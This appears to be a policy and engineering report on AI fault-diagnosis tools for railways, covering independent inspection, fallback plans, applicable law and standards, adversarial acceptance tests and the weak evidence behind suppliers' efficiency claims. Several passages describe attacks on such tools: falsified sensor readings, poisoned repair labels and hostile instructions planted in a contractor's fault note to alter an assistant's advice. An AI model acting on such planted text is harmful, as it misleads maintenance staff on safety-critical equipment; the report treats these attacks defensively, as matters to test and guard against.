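*Enhancing Railways with Industry 4.0* (Vaiola, Boccellino and colleagues, 2025) describes a signalling computer in which two processors calculate the same result and send a command only if their results match. This catches a fault in one processor, but if both receive the same false input, they will produce the same wrong result. In The Straits Times, Soh calls Jarvis a "single source of truth". That is convenient for engineers who used to search through paper manuals, but an engineer who checks a Jarvis alarm against records in Jarvis has not made an independent check.

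Asking a second AI has similar limits. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven language models data from a simulated chemical plant and the diagnosis of a conventional specialist model. The specialist alone was right 83% of the time, while the language models that had seen its diagnosis were right only 77% of the time. They did worse because they gave a wrong answer in 149 of the 875 cases where the specialist was right, and the right answer in only 87 of the 175 cases where it was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 never abandoned a correct answer of its own, but also never accepted a correction. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all the corrections, but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong.

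The specialist's errors in this test occurred without any manipulation. A falsified reading would reach both models and could mislead both. Adding more language models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 91%.

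### Random inspection

An inspection is almost independent of the diagnostic system if a person opens the machine and measures it with a separate instrument, and if the system doesn't choose which machines to inspect. Suppose staff pick 10 of the 1,000 machines at random each week. In the earlier example, an inspector could have noticed the friction for 40 weeks before the machine stalled. The chance that staff inspect that machine at least once in those weeks is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If an attacker hides ten such faults, the chance of finding at least one is 98%.

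Random inspection therefore protects any one machine poorly but is good at discovering widespread manipulation. One fixed visit a year would find the single fault more often, in 77% of cases, but would take nearly twice as many visits, and a contractor who knows the date can prepare for it. Random visits also let the railway estimate how many faults the model misses. The inspector should record the machine's condition before seeing the model's diagnosis, for the same reason that a controller should enter a likely cause first.

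Visual inspection works well for point machines because staff know where each one is. Vaiola and colleagues describe periodic visual inspection as the cheapest maintenance method but an ineffective one when nobody knows exactly where the defects are, as on a long stretch of plain track.

### Returning to scheduled maintenance

If the railway no longer trusts the tool, it can return to inspecting machines on fixed dates, but only if it still has the staff. Three 45-minute visits a year to each of 1,000 machines take about 43 hours a week. An operator that has cut this to one visit needs only 14 hours and may have reassigned the other crews. Restoring the old schedule would take another 29 hours a week, more than a single crew's entire weekly time on the track. The operator could start with the junctions that have no alternative route and the machines that have gone longest without a visit.

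Staff may also be out of practice, and evidence from medicine suggests this can happen quickly. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies found abnormalities at a lower rate once it was no longer available. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, suspected overreliance was part of the cause. A railway could guard against this by having crews diagnose some faults every month without the tool.

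The operator should decide in advance what will trigger the change. The trigger could be a supplier shutting down the service, an unexplained disagreement between sensors at several machines, or two random inspections in a month that find faults the model missed. Without such a rule, managers would have to decide whether to spend crew time on a mere suspicion, and a well-hidden attack gives them little reason for suspicion.

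## What do laws and standards require, and how is compliance tested?

Railways in the EU, Britain, the United States and Singapore are legally required to protect important computer systems and report serious incidents. None of these requirements directly obliges them to show that a fault detector still works when someone tries to fool it. Standards and official guidance come closer to requiring this, but they bind an operator only if a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory.

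### What binds operators and what only advises them

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large train operators and infrastructure managers, through national law | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers; give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours | In force; countries had until October 2024 to pass national laws, and many were late |
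| Britain: ROGS safety regulations | Train operators, infrastructure managers, maintenance organisations | Run a safety management system and control the risks of changes | In force |
| Britain: NIS Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services, including some railways | Take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures | In force, with a bill to widen them |
| US: rail security directives from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Freight and passenger railways that TSA designates | Separate networks, control access, monitor and patch systems; report incidents within 24 hours | Temporary, so TSA has to keep renewing them; it proposed permanent rules in November 2024 |
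| Singapore: Cybersecurity Act | Owners of designated critical systems, with land transport among the sectors | Assess risks every year, commission an audit at least every two years, report incidents | In force; Parliament amended it in 2024 to cover critical systems that suppliers own |

An operator that let an intruder falsify bearing temperatures could breach several of these rules. But a regulator could find an operator compliant without asking how well its diagnostic model resists altered readings.

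British safety law covers some security failures too. The National Protective Security Authority's *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety* explains that a security weakness can create a safety hazard, so failing to secure a system might breach safety rules. ROGS does not cover suppliers, but an operator can't guarantee safety without assurance from them. Mather told Parliament in November 2025 that the industry is responsible for assessing how to introduce AI safely, under the oversight of the Office of Rail and Road. An AI maintenance tool therefore appears to go through the same assessment as any other change to the railway. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still in progress in March 2026, when the law firm Backhouse Jones expected it to extend regulation to critical suppliers.

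The NPSA code is only advice, and NPSA warns readers not to quote it as if it were a specification. According to the code, engineers can no longer assume that a system is immune from attack because an "air gap" separates it from the outside world. This matters for tools like Jarvis, whose chatbot SMRT describes as not connected to the internet.

The Department for Transport's *Guidance on Rail Rolling Stock Procurement Specifications* (2026) is also advisory. It applies to purchases of passenger trains, including metro trains and trams (Department for Transport, *Rail rolling stock procurement*, web page, 2026). Its requirements become binding when a buyer puts them into a contract, so the department tells buyers to state in the invitation to tender which requirements are mandatory and which leave the method to the supplier.

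Singapore does not publish a list of its designated critical systems, so outsiders can't tell whether Jarvis is one of them. The country's Cyber Security Agency has published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems. More may follow for AI agents. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported on 7 October that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks because agents are becoming more autonomous.

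### Is a rail maintenance tool "high-risk" under the AI Act?

Most technical duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the classification and the dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system can become high-risk in two ways.

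Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. For infrastructure, it covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list rail traffic, so a tool that monitors point machines is not high-risk under Annex III. The status of a tool that monitors a railway's own power supply is less clear, because it might count as part of the electricity supply.

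Annex III also covers systems intended to allocate tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. A maintenance tool that gives difficult jobs to the technicians with the best repair records could therefore be high-risk, whatever equipment it monitors. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile individuals.

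Annex I instead lists EU product laws. Under this route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and an independent body must assess the product before sale or use. The list includes the directive on rail interoperability, which covers mainline trains and signalling but not metros or trams.

A component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The table applies this definition to three kinds of tool.

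| Tool | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that predicts when a point machine will stall | Probably not | If it misses a fault, the signalling holds the trains |
| On-board monitor for wheel bearings | Probably | It gives warning of a fault that can derail a train |
| Chatbot that suggests what to inspect | Unclear | It assists staff, but could leave out a check on which safety depends |

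A supplier can reasonably argue that its bearing monitor only adds to existing inspections, so a train with a failed monitor is as safe as it was before the monitor was installed, provided the railway still inspects as often. The argument is much less convincing if the railway cuts inspections because it has the monitor.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the amended test as narrower. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) supports that reading. It lets the provider, the company that develops the system, define the system's intended purpose, and it excludes systems that only improve efficiency or convenience. But the amended Act still classifies a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the provider sells it purely to save money. The provider's sales material also counts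 as evidence of the system's purpose, so a company that advertises fewer derailments would struggle to claim that its monitor is unrelated to safety.

A safety monitor must also be part of a product that the rail directive covers. A bearing monitor delivered with a new mainline train fits this requirement well, but office software that analyses the same readings overnight fits less well because it may not be a component of the train.

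Even if the on-board monitor is high-risk, the AI Act's detailed requirements do not apply to it directly, because the rail directive is listed in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rail rules on AI safety components. Until it does, the Act does not require the supplier of a bearing monitor to test it against attack.

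A typical maintenance tool is therefore not high-risk, and one that is high-risk as part of a train is still not directly subject to the Act's technical duties. Those duties do apply to the tool that assigns jobs by technicians' performance, so the law could require a supplier to protect a system against manipulation because it evaluates staff, but not because it detects worn bearings.

The amended Act applies the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. The European Parliament said the delay was needed so that standards and support measures could be in place first. The instruction to take AI requirements into account in rail rules has applied since 27 July 2026.

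### What Article 15 would require

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure throughout its life, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its safeguards must address poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made models, and inputs designed to cause a mistake. The last category would cover altered vibration readings and, most likely, instructions hidden in a fault note.

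The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. This could apply to a fault detector that retrains on readings from faults it has missed.

It sets no maximum error rate and no test method. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, including the level of robustness and security it has tested. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves some doubt about whether insiders are covered. The contractor in the earlier example had permission to write fault notes, but not to change the assistant's advice. A court could reasonably treat the planted instruction as unauthorised, but the wording doesn't make this certain.

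Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so its provider may not have to prove them separately. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, and its main duties start in December 2027. It covers products from smartphones to locomotives, according to UNIFE (2026), the European association of rail suppliers. UNIFE and two operators' associations published guidance on it in April. For many rail suppliers, this law will probably matter more than the AI Act because it applies whether or not a system is classified as high-risk.

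### Do the security standards cover the model?

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Engineers divide the equipment into zones, which group devices with similar security needs, and conduits, which connect the zones. They then choose a target security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 protects against sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against such attackers who also have extensive resources and strong motivation.

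CLC/TS 50701 adapts this approach to railways. NPSA quotes its aim, which is to prevent intentional attacks from reducing the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of railway systems. Fooling a fault detector reduces reliability, so the aim covers such attacks, but the methods come largely from IEC 62443.

A receiving system that follows IEC 62443 can check that a message came from the right unit, that nobody altered it on the way, and that the value is in a valid range. The false reading from the earlier monitoring unit, which reports 2.0 amperes instead of 2.6 because someone has changed its calibration, passes all three checks. Other controls in the standard protect the model indirectly by making it harder to get into the unit and change the calibration. But the standard offers no way to measure how far a small change in the readings alters the diagnosis, and it has no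 test for false repair labels or for a hostile sentence in an authorised contractor's note.

An international standard for rail cybersecurity, IEC 63452, is being developed. Rail Engineer's *Fleet cyber security* expected it to be published in March 2026, but in September Nugent (2026) still called it "emerging" in *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde*. Aldegunde, who works for the assurance company DNV and belongs to the group drafting the standard, discussed a trial of the draft on a driverless monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros, in the Dominican Republic. It is not yet clear whether the final text will cover machine learning.

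The Department for Transport already recommends IEC 63452 to train buyers, and expects a supplier's security plan to follow it or an equivalent. A buyer should name the draft or edition it means, because otherwise the two sides could later disagree about what the supplier promised.

### Guidance written for AI

Two American documents deal with AI more directly, though neither is binding on railways. One is a set of principles for using AI in operational technology, which the US agency CISA published in December 2025 with agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The principles advise operators to learn how AI can fail, use it only where the benefit justifies the risk, test and govern it, and keep people and fail-safe mechanisms in place. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The advice is sensible, but it includes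 no test that an operator could pass or fail.

The US standards institute NIST published a classification of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which the attack occurs. Its categories include evasion, poisoning, theft of private data and prompt injection. An operator can use it as a checklist to make sure a test plan covers every category. It doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many failures to accept.

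### An acceptance test

An operator can fill this gap by writing its own test into the contract. The example below returns to the imaginary railway with 1,000 point machines. The testers work on a copy of the software and a spare machine at a training site, never on equipment in service.

The operator first describes the attacker, including what they can read, what they can change and how long they have. One attacker might control a single monitoring unit and have a year of stolen readings, but not know the model. Another might be a contractor who can file fault notes but can't see the assistant's answers. Without such a description, a claim that the tool resists 99% of attacks means very little, since the attacks tested could have been random noise.

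The testers must then be free to adapt. Over a fixed period, such as ten working days, they learn how the defence works, try an attack, study why it failed and revise it. Nasr and colleagues' tests showed that trying a list of known attacks isn't enough. If an attack succeeds only because the testers know more than the stated attacker would, they repeat it with less knowledge so that the operator learns how much of its protection depends on secrecy.

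Results need a separate line for each type of fault. In this invented example, the testers try to hide 200 faults.

| Fault | Cases | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| Object between the rails | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| Faulty lock | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Loose cable | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| All faults | 200 | 10 (5%) | 24 (12%) |

If the contract allowed the tool to miss 15% of all faults under attack, the tool would pass even though the attacker could hide every loose cable. The contract should therefore set a separate limit for each type of fault.

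Ten cases are also too few to show that a tool rarely misses a fault. If it found all ten loose cables, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim that the rate is below 5%, it would have to find 59 out of 59. The imaginary railway has only 50 recorded failures of all kinds, so its testers would have to create faults on the spare machine, and the measured miss rate would still apply only to the attacks they tried.

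The operator can set the limit on false alarms according to how many its crew has time to check. If it reserves 10 of the crew's 21 hours a week for repairs, the other 11 allow about 15 checks of 45 minutes, or roughly 760 a year. About 40 of these will be for true alarms, which leaves time for 720 false ones. With 51,950 healthy readings a year, the false-alarm rate under attack must stay below about 1.4%.

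For a language assistant, the equivalent of a missed fault is an answer that leaves out a compulsory check, and the equivalent of a false alarm is one that recommends an unnecessary job. Testers should count both kinds of error, with and without hostile text in the records.

In the fallback drill, a manager switches off the diagnostic tool on an agreed night without warning the control room. The operator measures how long staff take to notice, and checks whether they can find the manuals and recent alarms outside the tool and restore a clean model and its data. The operator also checks the inspection plan, which fails if it doesn't say which machines come first. One crew doing nothing else can visit 28 machines a week, so it would take about 36 weeks to reach all 1,000.

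The operator repeats the test after each model update, because retraining can remove a protection that worked before. Rerunning every stored attack takes little effort and can be automated, but it finds only old weaknesses that have returned. Testers should therefore spend a few days trying new attacks after any major change, including a change of the language model behind an assistant. The supplier has to announce such changes, because the model in a cloud service might otherwise change without the railway noticing.

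### How the standards compare with this test

| Part of the test | AI Act, Article 15 | IEC 62443 | Department for Transport guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attacker | Not specified | Yes, through security levels | Yes, through a risk assessment and security levels |
| Attacks on the model | Named, without a method or limit | No | Corrupted data is a named risk, without a model test |
| Attacks that adapt | Not specified | Not for models | Penetration test with full knowledge of the system |
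| Results by fault type | Not specified | No | Not specified |
| Error rates under attack | Tested robustness in the instructions, no limit | No | Not specified |
| Fallback | Backup plans are optional | Backup and recovery functions | Plans for containment and recovery |
| Retesting | Consistent performance for life | Checks of security functions | After major changes, including software |

The British guidance comes closest in practice to covering these systems, although its testing requirements do not mention machine learning. It requires a white-box penetration test, in which testers try to break in, before a train enters service. The test also covers supporting trackside tools, and the train must be configured as it will be in passenger service. The guidance lists "incorrect or corrupted data inputs" among the threats to minimise, including those that produce undesirable outputs without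 a full malfunction, a description that fits a fooled fault detector quite well.

A buyer could therefore add the diagnostic model to the scope of a penetration test the supplier already has to commission. The test team would need someone who knows machine learning, because the guidance calls only for experience in security and railway systems. The Department for Transport also expects suppliers to keep a catalogue of each component's maker, name, version and known weaknesses. If the buyer has the model's version and training data added to that catalogue, the supplier must record a change whenever it retrains the model, and the contract can require a new test after each change.

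## Are the reported efficiency gains real?

Even with a strict acceptance test in the contract, an operator still has to decide whether the tool is worth buying. Published efficiency gains help only a little, because most are targets or suppliers' own statements. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) has measured how many track defects an AI tool can find, but the results it announced don't include the tool's effect on delays.

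These claims deserve different weight. A target is what an organisation hopes to achieve, though the hope may be well founded. A supplier's statement may come from real measurements, but the supplier chose what to measure and which results to publish. A pilot tests a tool for a few months on a few trains. The best evidence would come from an independent evaluation, in which someone with no stake in the result chooses what to measure in advance and checks the raw data. JR East and the MTA cite no such evaluation for the figures below, and neither does the press report that gives Hitachi's figures.

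### JR East's 30% target

JR East aims to resume service about 30% sooner after equipment failures on Tokyo's Yamanote Line. The figure comes from a simulation of one event in which recovery took about seven hours. JR East estimated that its new equipment would have saved about two of those hours, or 29%. This makes a saving plausible, but the percentage could be quite different for another event.

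The new equipment consists of pantograph cameras, whose pictures an AI system checks, and inspection drones. Without the cameras, JR East learns of a damaged pantograph late and then has to inspect the whole stretch of line the train has used. The cameras should narrow the search, and drones stationed beside the track should reach the damage sooner than staff on foot. The 30% covers both, and JR East doesn't say how much time each would save, so the gain from AI diagnosis alone is unknown. In a night-time test near Shimbashi Station in January 2026, a drone flew stably and sent clear pictures, but that is little evidence of how much sooner trains would run again.

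Jiji Press applies the 30% figure to disruptions caused by equipment problems in general. The simulation doesn't support such a broad claim, since a pantograph camera can't help with a stuck point machine. JR East's figure for its newer signalling-recovery tool, a halving of recovery times in complex cases, is also a target.

### What suppliers report

Hitachi presented the most detailed figures, for its monitoring system on Great Western Railway's Class 800 and 802 trains in Britain, at the Japanese technology fair CEATEC in October 2026. According to Ubergizmo's *Hitachi Uses AI to Spot Train Problems Before They Cause Delays* (2026), Hitachi reported 50% less downtime for bogie overhauls, 37% less routine maintenance work, a 26% smaller stock of maintenance materials and a 47% increase in "operational efficiency". It also reported 481 more days of train availability a year.

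Ubergizmo labels these results as company-reported, and its article gives no baseline period or comparison fleet. The 47% figure means little unless Hitachi explains what it counts as efficiency. Spread over a fleet of about 90 trains, the 481 days come to roughly five days per train, or 1.5% of the year. That is like having one extra train, which is worthwhile but much less striking than 50%. Both figures can be right because a train spends only a small part of its life in bogie overhauls.

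An operator can cut routine maintenance by 37% by deciding to do less of it, so Hitachi would also have to show that failures didn't increase before the cut could count as evidence that the software detects faults well. Its other example, the Copenhagen Metro, reports punctuality above 99%, but without the figure from before the monitoring system, nobody can tell whether the system contributed anything. Copenhagen's trains are also automated, so they would make a poor comparison with a conventional railway.

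Two versions of Alstom's *High performance solutions* (2024) give quite different figures for software that analyses operating logs. According to the version in Railway Age, the software can halve the time a diagnosis takes. The version in Railway International claims that troubleshooting can be eight times faster, with 90% accuracy in identifying reasons for failure.

The eightfold figure comes from one example, in which the software went through about 1,000 log variables and narrowed the search to a dozen probable causes. Technicians would still have to work through those. The 90% figure could mean that the software's top answer is right nine times out of ten, or only that the right answer is somewhere on the list.

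A more dramatic claim is that Alstom in India cut the analysis of signalling logs from weeks to under two hours. No original document with a baseline or method appears to be public. If the "weeks" included time spent waiting for a specialist and the two hours cover only the analysis, much of the reported gain would come from removing that wait.

SMRT has given no figure for Jarvis's efficiency gains. Its chief executive, Ngien, said engineers can now analyse the cause of a failure in "double quick time", according to Chng, who also describes Jarvis as still in its early stages. Computer Weekly compares Jarvis, which directs technicians to the exact machine, with a search across hundreds of kilometres of track. That is probably an unfair baseline, because signalling normally reports which set of points has failed to lock. Jarvis could help more with recurring faults that haven't yet stopped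 a train, or with old records that describe locations inconsistently.

Forecasts for a whole industry are even weaker. The New Indian Express' *AI to transform railway safety systems* cites estimates that Indian Railways spends 65–70% of its maintenance budget on existing assets. It reports that unnamed experts believe predictive maintenance could reduce this to below 50%, but gives no method for the forecast. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily save money. A railway that spends 70 million rupees of a 100 million rupee maintenance budget on existing assets could reach 50% by spending another 40 million on something else.

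### New York's track-inspection trial

The trial of TrackInspect, a prototype that Google built for the MTA, did produce a measurement. Google put Pixel phones on subway cars to record vibration and sound, and machine-learning models were used to detect patterns that suggested a track defect. Inspectors then walked to the places the system had highlighted, and their reports helped train the models further. Engadget's *MTA strapped Google Pixels to subway cars to spot track defects* reports that the trial used six phones on four cars from September 2024 to January 2025.

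MTA (2025) reports that the phones collected 335 million sensor readings and 1,200 hours of audio, and that the system identified 92% of the defect locations that inspectors found. This is a useful result for such cheap equipment. But the announcement doesn't give the number of defects. It also omits the false-alarm rate, which matters because a system that flagged the entire line would have identified 100% of those locations.

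How inspectors found the defects also matters. Suppose a stretch of track has 100 defects and the system highlights 60 of them. Inspectors check those places and confirm all 60, and on their ordinary rounds they find 5 of the other 40. The system has identified 60 of the 65 known defects, or 92%, although it missed 40 of the 100. *The New York City Subway Is Using Google Pixels*, a WIRED article, says inspectors pinpointed the defects later, but neither account makes clear whether they searched without knowing what the system had highlighted. The MTA could resolve this doubt about the detection rate by sending inspectors to randomly chosen stretches without showing them the alerts.

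Choosing among many models can also inflate a result. Slashdot's *The New York City Subway Is Using Google Pixels*, a summary of the WIRED article, reports that the trial ran its data through 200 prediction models. A model that really finds 80% of defects has about a 2% chance of finding at least 46 out of 50 (92%). If 200 such models made independent errors, the chance that at least one would find 46 or more is 98%. Real models share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, and it disappears if the developers test the chosen model on new defects. The MTA doesn't say whether they did.

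The MTA also calls the approach cost-effective, but Google supplied the prototype free of charge. The cost of equipping a whole fleet, running the cloud service and checking the alerts could change that judgement.

Many pilots are even shorter. Mass Transit's *Transit Tech Lab unveils proof-of-concept results from 2026 cohort* describes eight-week tests by 17 companies with New York's transit agencies. One company fitted sensors to a commuter rail car to monitor track. A line with ten failures a year would have one or two in eight weeks, so such a test can show that equipment works but not that it prevents breakdowns. The lab has supported 126 proofs of concept, and 23 technologies have reached commercial scale, which is 18% if each began as one of these tests. Some recent ones may still reach that scale, but operators should be wary of treating a successful demonstration as a forecast of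 savings.

### Why faster diagnosis shortens a stoppage by less

Even an accurate measurement of faster diagnosis can sound better than it is, because diagnosis is only part of a stoppage. Time to restore service runs from the failure until trains move again. Suppose a 60-minute stoppage consists of 10 minutes of reporting, 15 of travel, 20 of diagnosis and 15 of repair. A tool that cuts diagnosis by 75% saves 15 minutes, so the stoppage becomes 25% shorter. If the tool covers only 40% of stoppages, and the others last equally long, the total falls by 10%:

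total reduction = share of stoppages covered × share of time spent on diagnosis × cut in diagnosis time

= 0.40 × (20/60) × 0.75 = 0.10

The table applies the same calculation to Alstom's two figures and to an instant diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Length of one stoppage | Cut in that stoppage | Cut in all stoppage time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes half the time | 50 minutes | 17% | 7% |
| Takes 75% less time | 45 minutes | 25% | 10% |
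| Is eight times faster | 42.5 minutes | 29% | 12% |
| Is instant | 40 minutes | 33% | 13% |

Making diagnosis eight times faster instead of twice as fast would reduce total stoppage time by only five more percentage points. Covering more kinds of fault would often help more than further speed. Halving diagnosis time for every stoppage would cut the total by 17%, which is more than instant diagnosis for 40% of stoppages would achieve.

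Wrong diagnoses reduce the saving. Suppose the tool takes 5 minutes and is wrong in 10% of cases. In those cases, the crew spends 15 minutes on the wrong repair, 20 on a diagnosis without the tool and 15 on the right repair, so the stoppage lasts 80 minutes. The average becomes 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 80 = 48.5 minutes, and the saving shrinks from 25% to 19%. In this example, the tool would save time on average unless it was wrong in more than about 43% of cases. That leaves a wide margin for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who could choose which cases the tool got wrong would pick those where a mistake does the most harm.

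The share of a stoppage spent on diagnosis varies between railways. On a remote line, travel may take much longer than diagnosis. But diagnosis may take up most of the stoppage when a track-circuit fault is hard to find, and JR East's recovery tools could then save a lot of time. An operator can work out its own figures from the timed logs its controllers already keep.

Passengers see even less of the gain, because delays also have causes unrelated to diagnosis. dpa-AFX's *KI soll Bahnreisen effizienter und zuverlässiger machen* (2026) describes "Talk to my train", an AI assistant for maintenance teams that Alstom presented at the InnoTrans trade fair in Berlin, but gives no measured saving for it. According to the report, passengers in Germany have noticed little of such progress so far, and an ageing network is the main reason for delays and cancellations. Quicker diagnosis can shorten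 breakdowns on worn-out track but does not remove the need to replace it.

### Improvement after a bad year

Operators often invest in reliability after an unusually bad period. Such periods partly reflect chance, so the next one will usually be better whatever the operator does, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a line averages 10 faults a year and has 16 in one year. If nothing about the line has changed, the expected number for the next year is still 10, a fall of 37.5%. An operator that installed a tool after the bad year could easily credit it with the whole improvement.

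Such years are not particularly rare. If faults occur independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a line that averages 10 a year has about a 5% chance of 16 or more. On a network with 20 such lines, there is a 63% chance that at least one has such a year. A line that has had such a year is the most likely to get the new tool.

A bad year may have a real cause. If wear had raised the line's average from 10 faults a year to 13, the expected fall after a year with 16 faults would be 19%, and without repairs the line would stay worse than before. Comparing the new period with several earlier years is therefore safer than comparing it with the bad year alone.

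SMRT introduced Jarvis in Singapore in January 2026, after a series of disruptions on several lines between July and September 2025. *Rail reliability taskforce sets long term reforms to strengthen Singapore network* (Higgins, 2026) reports that the official review found unrelated causes in signalling, power supply and trains. A cluster of unrelated faults is consistent with bad luck, although an ageing network could also produce one. Some improvement in 2026 was therefore likely even without Jarvis.

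Other reforms ran alongside Jarvis. Singapore's Land Transport Authority planned extra power substations, more spare parts, earlier renewal of trains and signalling, and longer closures for engineering work. New procedures affect the same equipment as Jarvis, requiring staff to secure defective points more quickly so that trains can pass at reduced speed. If delays from point-machine faults fall, the operator would need to separate the effect of this procedure from that of earlier warnings, which it can't do from the total number of delays alone.

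JR East faces a similar problem. Jiji Press reports that its camera and drone plan followed pantograph damage in May 2025 that affected about 250,000 people, and several large power outages in early 2026. In *Building a Railway Transportation System That Customers Can Use* (2026), the company also announced about 30 billion yen more for repairs than in the previous year, new inspection procedures and larger stocks of spare parts. If service recovers faster in 2027, these other changes may be part of the reason.

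### How many failures a comparison needs

Failures on a well-run railway are rare, so chance can hide a real improvement as easily as it can produce a false one. Suppose an operator compares equal periods before and after introducing a tool. It expects B failures in the first period and, if the tool prevents 20% of failures, 0.8B in the second.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its average, so the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is √(B + 0.8B). The usual standards are a 5% level, which limits the chance of finding a change where there is none, and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall of the stated size. To meet both, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the level and 0.84 for the power):

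0.2B = 2.8 × √(1.8B)

B = 2.8² × 1.8 / 0.2² ≈ 350

The operator therefore needs about 350 failures in the first period. The table gives the same calculation for falls of other sizes. Its last column uses the imaginary railway from earlier, whose 1,000 point machines have 50 failures a year in total.

| Real fall in failures | Failures needed before the change | Years needed before, and again after |
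|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 47 | 1 |
| 30% | About 150 | 3 |
| 20% | About 350 | 7 |
| 10% | About 1,500 | 30 |

With one year of data from before a tool was introduced and one year from after, an operator could detect that failures had halved, but would probably miss a 20% fall. On a line with 10 failures a year, detecting a 20% fall would take 35 years of data from each period, by which time the operator would have replaced most of the equipment. Pooling data from several lines or operators would help, provided they all use the tool in a similar way.

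Real failures also tend to cluster, for instance during a heatwave. If clustering doubles the variance, the number of failures needed also doubles. Counting delay minutes instead doesn't avoid the problem, since one very long disruption can outweigh hundreds of short ones.

### Better ways to test a tool

No comparison removes every problem, but some evaluation designs deal with more of them than others.

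| Design | What the operator compares | What it helps to rule out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after study | One line in two periods | Permanent differences between lines | Regression to the mean, other reforms, weather |
| Matched lines | A line with the tool and a similar line without it | Changes that affect both lines | Reforms on only one line, a poor match |
| Staggered introduction | Depots that already have the tool and depots still waiting for it | Choosing the worst depots first, if the order is random | Too few depots, staff who share what they learn |
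| Silent running | Hidden predictions and later faults | The effect of an alarm on the outcome | Staff might respond badly to real alarms |

Suppose failures fall from 50 to 40 on a line with the tool and from 50 to 45 on a matched line without it. The first line now has 80% of its earlier failures and the second 90%, so the estimated reduction due to the tool is 1 − 0.80/0.90, or 11%, not 20%. Even that estimate is uncertain because the counts are so small, and its 95% range runs from a halving of failures to an increase of nearly 60%.

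Finding a matched line can be difficult. The first phase of Jarvis covers Singapore's North-South and East-West Lines. Higgins reports that renewal of the North East Line's power supply was due to begin in 2026, so using that line as the comparison could make Jarvis look less effective than it is. Monitoring systems on Singapore's lines also have different specifications, although the authority plans a common standard.

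New York's MTA tested TrackInspect on the A line, where a large renewal is now starting. Metro Magazine's *New York MTA Launches Historic $1.9B Signal, Track Modernization Project* (2026) reports that the MTA will modernise track and replace nearly century-old signals along the A and C lines in Brooklyn and Queens. This work could reduce delays by itself, so a fall in delays there over the next few years would be weak evidence that the phones help. The MTA would learn more by introducing the phones on several other lines in random order.

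Staggered introduction has little downside when an operator can't equip every depot at once. As SMRT extends Jarvis to track and power systems, it could draw lots to decide which sections of line get the new modules first. Sections without the modules yet would have the same weather and most of the same reforms as those with them.

In silent running, the software analyses live data and stores its predictions, but maintenance staff don't see them. Operators can then count how many faults the software would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Half a year of silent running on the imaginary railway would include about 25 failures. If the software predicted 20 of them, its detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% range of about 59% to 93%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is far more informative than comparing failure counts from two half-years, because every failure tests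 the software directly.

During silent running, the system's predictions are hidden from the maintenance team. Someone outside the team should see them and act on any that suggest danger, because an operator can't ethically ignore a warning that a wheel bearing is overheating. Silent running also doesn't test whether crews would have time to respond to the alarms, so it works best as a first stage before a staggered introduction.

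### Why nobody can count avoided failures

Suppliers sometimes count every repair that follows an alarm as a failure avoided, but once a crew has replaced a part, nobody can observe when it would have failed. The part might have broken the next day, lasted another five years or had no fault. SMRT's figure of more than 500 preventive inspections measures how much work Jarvis has triggered, not how many breakdowns it has prevented.

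The count also depends on what the operator would have done without the tool. In the earlier point-machine example, an inspector making three evenly spaced visits a year would have found the friction in time anyway, and one making a single visit would have found it in 77% of cases. If the software detects 40 such faults a year, a supplier could advertise 40 avoided failures, but the software avoids none compared with three visits a year and about nine compared with one.

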